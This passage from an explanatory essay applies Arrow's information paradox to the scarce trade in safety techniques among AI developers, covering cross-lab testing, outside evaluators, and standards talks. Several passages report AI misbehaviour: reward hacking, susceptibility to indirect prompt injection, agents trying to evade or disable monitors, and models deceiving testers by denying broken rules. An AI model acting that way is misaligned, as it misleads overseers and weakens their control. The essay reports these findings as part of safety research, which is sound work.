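# Arrow's information paradox and the missing market for AI safety know-how

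## What is Arrow's information paradox?

Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before having it, and no longer needs to pay for it afterward. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), while examining whether competitive markets put enough money into research. Economists and lawyers have since used it to explain why companies find it hard to sell unpatented ideas. It may also help explain why companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models seldom seem to sell or license safety techniques to one another.

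Suppose developer A has found a training method that stops its models from telling users a task is finished when it is not. Developer B's models have the same problem, and B would pay to fix it. B asks what the method is. A could say only that it works very well, but B would have little reason to believe that. A could instead explain that the method swaps two stages of training and adds a certain kind of example, but then B's engineers could try it that afternoon whether or not B pays. A foresees this and keeps the method secret, so B keeps working on a problem that A has already solved.

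### Arrow's argument

Arrow started from the standard result in welfare economics that, under certain conditions, perfect competition allocates resources so that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This result can fail for three classical reasons, and Arrow argued that all three apply to research. Research is uncertain because nobody can fully predict its output from its inputs. Its product is indivisible because a firm needs to learn a production method only once, whether it then makes ten units or ten million. The product also has low appropriability, meaning that whoever produces it captures only part of its value and cannot easily stop others from using it without paying.

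In a passage about demand, Arrow wrote that the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Most goods don't have this problem. A buyer can test-drive a car and return it, but B's engineers cannot return what they have learned. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on selling inventions with the help of AI agents, gives the example of Pythagoras, who could not have shown someone his theorem and then made them forget it if they didn't pay.

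Arrow wrote that there would be no problem if the seller could retain property rights in the use of the information, a proviso that later retellings sometimes drop. A could then let B read its files before they agreed a price, because B would still need A's permission to use what it had read. The paradox therefore depends on weak rights, and Arrow doubted that any law could make them strong enough. Nobody can clearly separate one item of information from similar ones, and employees take what they know to their next employer.

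His example was a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. Full appropriability would require a payment from everyone who uses the metal for that property. It would also require one from any inventor whom the discovery prompts to test chemically related metals, and another from whoever benefits from what that inventor finds. A safety method raises the same difficulty. If B hears that A's fix lay in the order of the training stages and then works out a different order of its own, B has used A's discovery, and it is hard to imagine a workable rule that would charge B the right amount for it. (Patents, the nearest thing to such a right, have limits of their own.)

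### Valuation, resale and leakage

Discussion of the paradox often runs together three difficulties that can occur separately.

The valuation problem is the paradox itself. B cannot judge the method's value without seeing it, but A cannot safely show it. The problem can arise with just one seller and one buyer.

The resale problem would remain even if B knew exactly what the method was worth and paid that much for it. B would then have a copy, which it could sell to developer C for anything above the small cost of passing it on. Arrow wrote that any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly. If five developers each valued the method at $4 million, A might hope for $20 million but receive little more than the first payment, because the other four would wait for a cheaper copy. The threat may be weaker among a handful of direct competitors, since B has reasons not to strengthen C.

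Information can leak even without a sale because, Arrow argued, using it productively reveals at least part of it. Once A releases a model that no longer misreports its work, every competitor learns that the behaviour can be fixed, and can question the model at length to see how its answers have changed. This leakage also lowers the price B would offer, because B can wait and learn from A's model instead.

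The distinction matters because each difficulty needs a different remedy. A test result from someone both sides trust would help B judge what the method is worth, but limiting resale would take something else, such as an enforceable promise not to pass the method on. Neither would stop outsiders from studying a released model. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, observes that economists who model resale have usually assumed that everyone knows what the information is worth, so their models leave out the valuation problem. When both problems are present, they can partly offset each other, because if B offers C a copy, C can't be sure that B has the method and is passing it on faithfully, and may prefer to buy from A, who discovered it.

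Arrow concluded that without legal protection, the owner of information can keep an effective monopoly only by using it themselves. He thought this was wasteful for society and often bad business for the owner, since someone else might make better use of the information. Half a century later, in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, Arrow (2012) was still puzzled by how little licensing seemed to earn. In simple theory, royalties should earn an innovator as much as a temporary monopoly does, and more if the licensee produces more efficiently. Yet he had the impression that licensing brought in only minor revenues. He gave no figures and left the question open, but his impression suggests that know-how is thinly traded outside AI too.

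### Buying at the average

Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect a piece of information may still decide whether to buy it, based on the average value of that class of information in past experience. He gave this as one example of a poor basis for deciding. He concluded only that, when an item's value differs between buyers, some will buy it when they shouldn't and others will fail to buy it when they should.

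The damage can be much greater if sellers know more than buyers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten safety techniques are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 million dollars to a buyer. Selling each one costs its seller 70% of that value, in engineers' time and lost advantage over a competitor. All ten trades are worth making, because the buyer gains more than the seller gives up. But the buyer cannot tell the techniques apart, so it offers their average value, $5.5 million. The sellers of the three best techniques decline, because selling would cost them $5.6 million, $6.3 million and $7 million. The remaining seven are worth only $4 million on average, and a buyer who realises this lowers the offer.

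| Offer ($ million) | Techniques still for sale, by value to the buyer | Their average value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 to 7 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | 1 to 5 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The process stops when only the two least valuable techniques are sold, at $1.5 million each. All ten trades would have created a total gain of $16.5 million, while these two create $0.9 million.

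Arrow's paper does not describe this unravelling. The economist George Akerlof explained the mechanism in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as his example. *Conditional Recall* (2025) applies it to information: sellers who hide what they have receive the average price, so those with valuable information leave, and the market shrinks until only worthless information is on offer.

Whether the market collapses that far depends on how much a seller loses by sharing the knowledge. If a seller gives up a share *k* of a technique's value, the *n* least valuable techniques can all trade at their average price only when (*n* + 1)/2 is at least *k* × *n*. Two techniques can sell when *k* is 70%, five can sell at 60%, and all ten sell at the first offer at 55% or below. The market collapses completely only if sellers lose more than half the value and the techniques range all the way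 down to worthless. The seller's loss therefore matters as much as the buyer's ignorance, and it could be large for a developer selling to a direct competitor.

The example also assumes that the buyer knows nothing about any particular technique or seller. Leppälä objects that buyers usually know a good deal. He calculates the most a buyer will pay by multiplying three factors: relevance (what the knowledge would be worth if correct), capability (the chance that the seller really has it) and reliability (the chance that the seller will hand it over truthfully). If A's method would be worth $10 million to B, and B puts capability at 60% and reliability at 90%, B should be willing to pay up to $5.4 million without seeing the method. A visible research budget or a good reputation can raise the buyer's estimate of capability. People buy news, weather forecasts and financial information every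 day without property rights in the contents, and Arrow himself had pointed to newspapers.

On this view, the paradox applies fully only when a seller cannot describe an idea without giving it away, and Leppälä regards such ideas as a special case. A's method is not obviously one of them, since A can describe what it achieves without describing how. B may still doubt whether a method that worked on A's models will work on B's, and neither A's reputation nor A's honesty can fully settle that.

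### What a missing market costs

Once knowledge exists, the lack of a market for it may be no loss. Passing it on costs little, so the best allocation in Arrow's analysis is to give it free to everyone who can use it, since any price would exclude some of them. He wrote that the difficulties of appropriation are an advantage for distributing knowledge that already exists. If A's method leaked to every developer tomorrow, more models would report their work honestly and nobody would have to repeat A's research. But A would have earned nothing from its competitors' use of the method, so it would have less reason to pay for developing the next one.

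This comfort is only available if the knowledge spreads. A developer that cannot sell a method may keep it secret and use it only to raise its own profits, which Arrow also counted as a form of ownership. Other developers then go without a method that already exists, and the discoverer still earns less than it is worth to all of them together. If the method is a safety technique, some of the harm from going without it may fall on users and the public, who have no part in the negotiation.

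Richard Nelson had made the companion argument three years before Arrow, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm pays for research as long as it expects its own returns to cover the cost, but much of the benefit of basic research falls outside the firm's business. Nelson therefore expected firms with more varied products to support more of it, since they have a better chance of using an unexpected result. He also described a tradeoff that any policy faces, because sharing knowledge freely makes the best use of what is already known but weakens the reward for discovering more. A chapter in the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) joins the two arguments. An idea's value to society is the sum of its benefits to everyone who uses it, but once the discoverer has revealed it, others can use it at almost no cost and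 have little reason to help pay for the original work.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to other research. Buyers find such results especially hard to assess and are likely to underestimate their value. A firm can profit from them only by restricting others' use of them, which slows later research. An AI developer's study of why models misreport their work would be closer to basic research than a fix for misreporting in one product.

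Arrow argued that research would receive enough money only if the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, paid for it. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals already carried out most basic research. He also looked at how research was bought by the American military, which paid the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee whatever the outcome and counted past performance towards the next contract. He likened this to professional services, where the client pays for someone's best judgement rather than a specified result. This arrangement partly avoids the paradox because the parties agree on payment before the information exists, but the buyer still commits money without knowing what the results will be worth.

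Nelson (2006) later wrote, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, that both early papers looked at research largely through the lens of market failure. He had come to think that explaining one institution by saying that another works badly is incomplete at best. The same caution applies to AI developers, who would not necessarily sell safety techniques if an obstacle to selling them went away.

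### Which safety know-how the paradox hits hardest

Safety know-how is knowledge of how to make AI models behave safely or resist misuse. Some forms are much easier to sell than others.

A published idea can no longer be sold, because any developer can read it for free. Before publication, it may be very easy to give away while describing it to a buyer, because a sentence or two can convey most of its value.

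The paradox is probably worst for negative results, meaning records of what failed. Suppose A has spent six months learning that a promising way of filtering training data does not reduce the harmful behaviour. The finding fits in one sentence, so telling B what it is gives B the whole product. A could advertise a list of failed approaches without naming them, but the list is worth something to B only if B was about to try one of them, and B would have to disclose its own plans to find out. Once A discloses the finding, B benefits by not running an experiment, which leaves no trace in B's models that A could point to when asking for payment.

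Recipe detail comes next. It consists of the settings, data mixtures and sequence of steps that turn a general idea into a working method. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the details of algorithms and training data may be important for commercial success, and that opponents of disclosure say it would reduce the incentive to invest. The paper is sceptical of this objection because computer security has become more open without apparently ruining the industry. A seller of recipe detail can state the result and withhold the steps. But B can check that the result carries over to its own models only by running the recipe on them, and under ordinary arrangements B must have the recipe to do that.

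Artefacts are finished objects such as classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), datasets and test suites. The valuation problem is often milder for them. B can send a classifier a thousand prompts and study the results while the program stays on A's computers, and A can show a sample of a dataset and keep the rest. But inspecting a test suite may make it less useful, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its models to pass them. The resale problem applies fully to all three, since a delivered file costs almost nothing to copy.

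Tacit knowledge is unwritten skill that people learn mainly by working with those who have it. According to Nelson, much of the understanding behind everyday practice in established technologies comes from practitioners' experience of what works, what does not and what sometimes goes wrong, and engineers rely on many solutions without knowing quite why they succeed. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) adds that knowledge is not always free to reuse, because people may first need costly training. Both points favour the seller, because they mean that a demonstration gives little away. B's staff could watch A's engineers diagnose a misbehaving model for a day and still be unable to do it themselves.

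Leppälä suggests that some knowledge that looks tacit may fail to spread only because buyers doubt the seller's capability or reliability. When the skill really does reside in people, the natural way to sell it is as a service, much like the research contracts Arrow described. But B can instead hire A's engineers, in which case they collect the payment and A gets nothing. Arrow listed this movement of staff between firms among the ways information spreads.

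## Do AI developers sell safety techniques to one another?

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no paid licence or sale of a particular safety technique between two leading AI developers. Private deals may still exist, because nobody has to announce a licence worth a few million dollars, and it would be hard to spot in the accounts of companies that earn billions. But a regular trade in techniques would probably have left some trace, since journalists learned of a confidential testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that the two companies seem never to have signed.

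The closest thing to an exception is Microsoft's licence from OpenAI. Under terms the two companies published in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models and systems until the end of 2030 at the latest. Microsoft also trains its own models, so one developer has contractual access to another's methods, presumably including some that make models safer. But the licence is part of a much larger partnership, so the companies didn't have to price any single technique. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which gives it less reason than an ordinary competitor to use what it learns against OpenAI.

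Developers seem to have things worth trading. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses, measures how often models engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google DeepMind model, had a rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had one of 50.9%. Google did best on a different problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan put the probability of compromise at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

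If know-how explains these gaps, Google could use some of OpenAI's, and Nvidia could use some of Google's. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the two Google models are different products, and a developer may know of a fix but decide that it would make a model too slow or less useful. A buyer can see from public scores like these that the seller has achieved the result, which eases part of the valuation problem, but can't tell whether the seller's method would work on the buyer's own models.

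### Models, warnings and techniques

Competing developers regularly trade in access to models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden* describes a deal that lets Google's cloud customers buy OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Cloud providers usually take a cut of such sales. Anthropic earned 47% of its 2025 revenue through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, both of which build competing models. The information paradox hardly affects this trade, because a customer can try a model for a few dollars and must keep paying to use it. If developer B bought access to developer A's model, B could confirm that the model reports its work honestly but would not learn how A trained it to do so.

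A developer might share threat information to warn others about a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or to report signs that criminals are using a model to write malicious software. The sender usually loses little by sharing it and has a reason to do so, because a competitor's public failure could damage confidence in the whole industry. The recipient learns what the threat is but may still have to work out how to defend against it.

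A safety technique is a training recipe, filter design or diagnostic skill that makes a model safer. Most of the cooperation that developers have announced concerns model access, warnings or common rules instead. An agreement to sell access or share warnings is little evidence of whether anyone would sell techniques.

### What developers give away

Developers publish a good deal of safety research. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives two examples from autumn 2026. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that testing a model with single prompts and counting how often it refuses may miss how it behaves as a conversation develops. In October, OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

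Both publications are about ways of finding problems. A competitor can adopt the ideas without paying, although the company that published them may gain credibility with customers, regulators and potential recruits. A paper can also show that a method works but leave out the settings and data another company would need to use it at full scale. Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

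Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025, which gives away more because others can run it. A researcher describes a situation to investigate. One AI model then plays the user and simulates tools in a conversation with the model under test, often over many turns, and another model reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception. A competitor can use Petri on its own models and write new scenarios for it, so the tool stays useful longer than a fixed list of questions would. In return, Anthropic may get outside improvements and results that it can compare with its own.

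B can use Petri to discover that its model misreports the work it has done, but B must then find its own way to retrain the model. Developers may find it easier to give away tests than repairs, because a test becomes more useful to the developer that wrote it when others report results on it, while a repair stops setting that developer's product apart once everyone has it.

Other exchanges stay within the industry. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members give each other warnings and receive warnings in return. The text of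 the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share or what happens to one that contributes nothing. The announced categories cover what can go wrong, and a member could report a flaw without sharing its fix.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published a survey of its members' safeguards, which shows how general the shared knowledge becomes when companies pool it in public. For removing dangerous material from training data, the survey lists automated classifiers, keyword filters and models that recognise subtler patterns, but it gives no company's settings or error rates. It includes more detail about weaknesses. A user can put filtered knowledge back by supplying it in a prompt, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge may also be reversible with modest effort. These warnings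 against relying on one method are useful, but much less specific than a developer's own record of which versions it tried and why each one failed.

### What specialist firms sell

Specialist firms sell AI safety products, but their visible customers are mostly companies that use AI. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* describes an alliance led by ServiceNow, a business software company. Its 11 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with the AI security firms HiddenLayer, WitnessAI and Zenity. The security firms supply tools that control how a customer's staff and AI agents behave, and ServiceNow helps them reach its own customers. The alliance's announced terms include no arrangement for Anthropic or OpenAI to buy safety methods from the security firms or from each other.

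The alliance also deals with the valuation problem in an ordinary commercial way. ServiceNow lists a product only after it passes qualification, certification and integration tests. Customers can then judge it partly on ServiceNow's word and partly on its performance, without the vendor having to reveal its methods. This works better for a tool built around a finished model than for a training recipe.

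Gray Swan works more closely with a developer, having created 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia on terms that are not public. It also publishes assessments of many companies' models. It says it funds these assessments itself and keeps editorial control over them.

Some outside specialists now work inside AI developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). They can also talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement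 learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Goodfire's role is the closest to selling a technique. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find and correct faults, and their main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire can provide this service without teaching OpenAI everything it knows, although OpenAI's staff will presumably learn something from working with Goodfire's. Goodfire will also publish its findings, so other developers will get some of the benefit. It is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI is paying for the work. Goodfire does not compete with OpenAI in selling general-purpose models.

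Anthropic has made a similar arrangement with METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models. Six METR employees will get much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic withholds user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. It cannot stop METR from publishing its analysis, but it can ask METR to redact information in certain predefined categories. METR will therefore see safety practices at two competing developers. Anything it publishes can help both, but it may not be able to tell one company what it learned in confidence at the other.

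### Buying firms and hiring people

A developer can also buy a specialist firm. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, a start-up whose software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. Promptfoo's core tool was already open source, so OpenAI was presumably paying mainly for the team, the commercial product and the customer relationships. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024, and its AI Defense product is now part of the ServiceNow alliance.

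An acquisition removes much of the resale problem because the old owners hand over the business and keep no copy to sell to someone else. The buyer can also examine the firm's customers, revenue and staff before committing, so it has more to go on than a description of an idea. But buying a firm is an expensive way to get one technique, and it isn't an option when the technique belongs to another leading developer, since Google, for example, can't realistically buy OpenAI to learn how it reduced reward hacking.

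Hiring researchers is cheaper than buying techniques, and probably more common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. A researcher who changes jobs brings tacit knowledge, such as judgement and working habits, and memories of what failed. These are the kinds of know-how that are hardest to sell by contract. Researchers are supposed to leave code and documents behind, and former employers sometimes sue over what departing staff take. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff has also said that breakthroughs spread informally between companies, which would require neither a sale nor a job change.

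### The 2025 pilot evaluation

The best-documented exchange between two leading developers took place in summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI called the exchange the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

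*OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* (Kumaresan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to the public. The testers used an API, which lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers. iAfrica adds that the companies gave each other special access to versions with fewer built-in safeguards, which lets a tester see how a model behaves when outside filters do not catch its mistakes.

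Each company used its own internal tests, according to SQ Magazine. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to support human misuse. Anthropic also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude would make up facts, give in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), follow a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, or scheme against the people in charge of it.

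Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. It saw some sycophancy in every model except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models generally handled conflicting instructions well. When Claude was unsure of a fact, it declined to answer in up to 70% of cases on some tests, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with queries that could cause real harm.

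These results showed each company where the other did better, but not how to catch up. For example, OpenAI learned that Claude was less likely to guess, but the published findings did not include the training method that made Claude cautious. The companies exchanged access and results, and no account of the pilot mentions a payment or the transfer of a training method. Some knowledge of testing did spread, because both companies published descriptions of what they had looked for, which any other developer could also read.

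The companies also ran the pilot while relations between them were strained. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. The companies could evidently agree on a limited safety test despite disagreeing about commercial use of the same models.

The table compares the pilot with the other ways in which safety know-how moves.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | What the source can keep | What the source gets in return |
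|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas, results and test designs | Full recipes, data and most failures | Credibility and outside scrutiny |
| Open tools such as Petri | Working code for finding faults | The training that repairs them | Outside use and improvements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Its own fixes | Other members' warnings |
| 2025 mutual testing | Access to models and findings about their faults | Training methods | The same access and findings from the other side |
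| Specialist products | A working control or test | The method inside the product | Fees, mainly from companies that use AI |
| Outside evaluators | Access to models, staff and internal records | Agreed exclusions, such as architecture at Anthropic | An independent assessment |
| Acquisition | A firm's staff, tools and records | Little, unless staff leave | The purchase price |
| Hiring | One person's skill and memory | Documents and code | Nothing; the employee earns a salary |

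### The cross-testing agreement of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed formalising their mutual testing. In *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, Rai (2026) described a legally binding agreement under which each company would use API access to test the other's commercially available models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the other's data. The proposal left out unreleased models, although testing those could have revealed faults before the public was exposed to them.

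Rai and Mint both wrote in September as if the negotiations were still going on, probably because they misunderstood their common source. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* placed the idea in the "recent past", before the summer's security incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, also reported that the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year. Ehsan, drawing on a summary by *The AI Daily Brief*, says that the companies reached the formal contracting stage and then abandoned the agreement "for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December.

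Musk had made a similar proposal at a conference, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Ehsan suggests several reasons a company might favour cross-testing and still refuse to sign. The tester would learn where a competitor's safeguards fail. It could also use the model's answers for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. And if a company released a model after a competitor had warned it of a danger, the warning could be used against the company in court.

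These explanations are conjecture, and the reported terms weaken the first two. Paying customers could already query the products covered by the agreement, although a formal test might have allowed deeper probing or less restricted use. The promise not to retain data would have made distillation a breach of contract, though the other side would have had to detect it. The promise would have done less to stop testers from using what they remembered. The legal risk seems harder to remove, because a useful test has to reveal the product's faults to the company, which can then no longer claim ignorance of them.

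Even a signed agreement would not have changed the trade in techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have received the other's findings about their own models. Either company could then have asked how the other had avoided a particular fault, but the reported terms did not require an answer.

### Talks on common standards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also began talks on common safety standards in 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks had been under way for several weeks and did not need an exemption from competition law (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

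Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay calling for a slower, more closely supervised AI race. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his proposals for outside evaluators with employee-like access, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to make the same commitment on evaluators. The discussion of evaluators led to the arrangements with METR and the other assessors.

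The companies planned to call their new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of its intended work. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises.

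The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would share that work with the US government's testing centre, or who its members would be. Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, and some people in the industry feared that the new body would become a barrier to competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

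The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It appears not to have launched by early December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists commitments to internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside assessment, and review by a board committee. The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

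That last promise comes closest to an exchange of techniques. A developer could use such a meeting to explain how its controls work, but the accord provides no payment for doing so. Common standards may instead specify a result and leave each company to work out how to reach it. A rule requiring models to report their work honestly would make A's training method more valuable to B, but B would still have to persuade A to share it.

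By the end of November there had been further calls for regulation but no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Talks on the accord did produce deadlines, all of them for commitments about each company's own controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and would aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

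### Research that stays inside

Some safety researchers complain that developers keep important work to themselves. One of them called this "safety hoarding" in 2025 and argued that a company might delay publication to protect its reputation, avoid attracting regulation or keep a selling point. Other teams would then waste time and computing power repeating the work, and some would release models without the safeguards it produced.

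The evidence comes mostly from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become harder to get permission to publish, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

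Researchers at Anthropic gave a more favourable account. One described a policy of publishing safety work even when this hurt the company commercially, although the company did not publish everything. Another said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. At OpenAI, a former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems until the company disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish. All three companies have published substantial safety research, some of it unflattering to their own models.

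The researcher who raised the complaint was confident that companies kept some safety research internal, but much less sure why. He thought that results too small to justify a paper and lack of time probably explained most of it. Some findings could also help attackers or speed up the development of more powerful models. He had at first urged support for the Frontier Model Forum as a remedy. After a reader pointed out that industry bodies vary widely in effectiveness, he conceded that he should probably have waited for independent evidence, since the Forum's sharing agreement was not public.

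Self-driving cars are a partial comparison. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why companies in that industry were reluctant to share crash data, and found that some treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. People who buy a self-driving car care whether it crashes. A business that buys an AI model will also pay to avoid everyday failures, such as an agent that deletes files, but it bears only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe that affects everyone. Developers may therefore have a stronger commercial reason to hoard techniques that make products more reliable than to hoard research on remote but very large risks.

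Whether a result could be sold depends partly on why the developer kept it private. If developer A has not published its training fix because nobody has had time to write a paper, B might be able to buy the details for a modest payment. If A is withholding the fix because honest reporting wins customers from B, the price would also have to cover the customers A would lose by sharing it.

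## Can a seller be paid after revealing the idea?

In theory, a seller can be paid after revealing an idea. A buyer that already knows it may still pay to keep competitors from learning it. Economists have also worked out how a seller might reveal only part of an idea, sell it in instalments, or rely on the buyer wanting to do business again. None of these answers to Arrow requires a patent or an enforceable promise of secrecy. The economists mostly had inventors and manufacturers in mind, so applying their results to safety know-how takes some inference.

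### Threatening to tell a competitor

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, considered an independent inventor with little money and a valuable but easily copied invention. The inventor can either sign a contract first, with payment depending on how the invention turns out, or reveal the invention and then negotiate. They found that a poor inventor who reveals first can expect a sizable share of the invention's market value.

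Signing a contract before revealing the idea may be safer for the seller, but people with worthless ideas can sign too. Suppose developer B promises a researcher a share of its profits if its models stop misreporting their work. Someone with a worthless method would accept and hope that B's own engineers fix the problem. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, note that such contracts pay little when many sellers have nothing to offer and the seller has little capital to put at risk.

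If the researcher reveals the method first, developer B can see what it is worth. B could then use it without paying. But the researcher can still tell developer C, and B may pay to prevent that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method earns B 100 if only B has it. If B and C both have it, each earns 30, and a developer without it earns nothing. Keeping the method from C is therefore worth up to 70 to B, but B can pay less because C would earn only 30 from the method and cannot offer the researcher more than that. If B offers 10, C can offer 20, which leaves both C and the researcher better off. Once B offers about 30, C cannot beat it, so the researcher stays quiet and B keeps about 70.

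B's payment has to depend on the researcher's silence. For example, B might owe the money only if it is still the only company profiting from the method a year later. Anton and Yao call this their "blackmail" model. The threat to tell C is credible because the researcher and C can both profit from a deal whenever B offers too little. C has not seen the method, but it can make its payment depend on its own later profits, so a researcher with a worthless method would get nothing. A cheated researcher might also tell C out of anger, but B could not count on that, and anger would not explain what happens if B makes a low offer instead of none.

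The table changes the profit from shared use and leaves everything else the same.

| Profit to each developer if both have the method | Most C could offer | Most B would pay for silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | The threat is empty, so B pays nothing |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | B pays about 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | B pays about 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | B pays about 50 |
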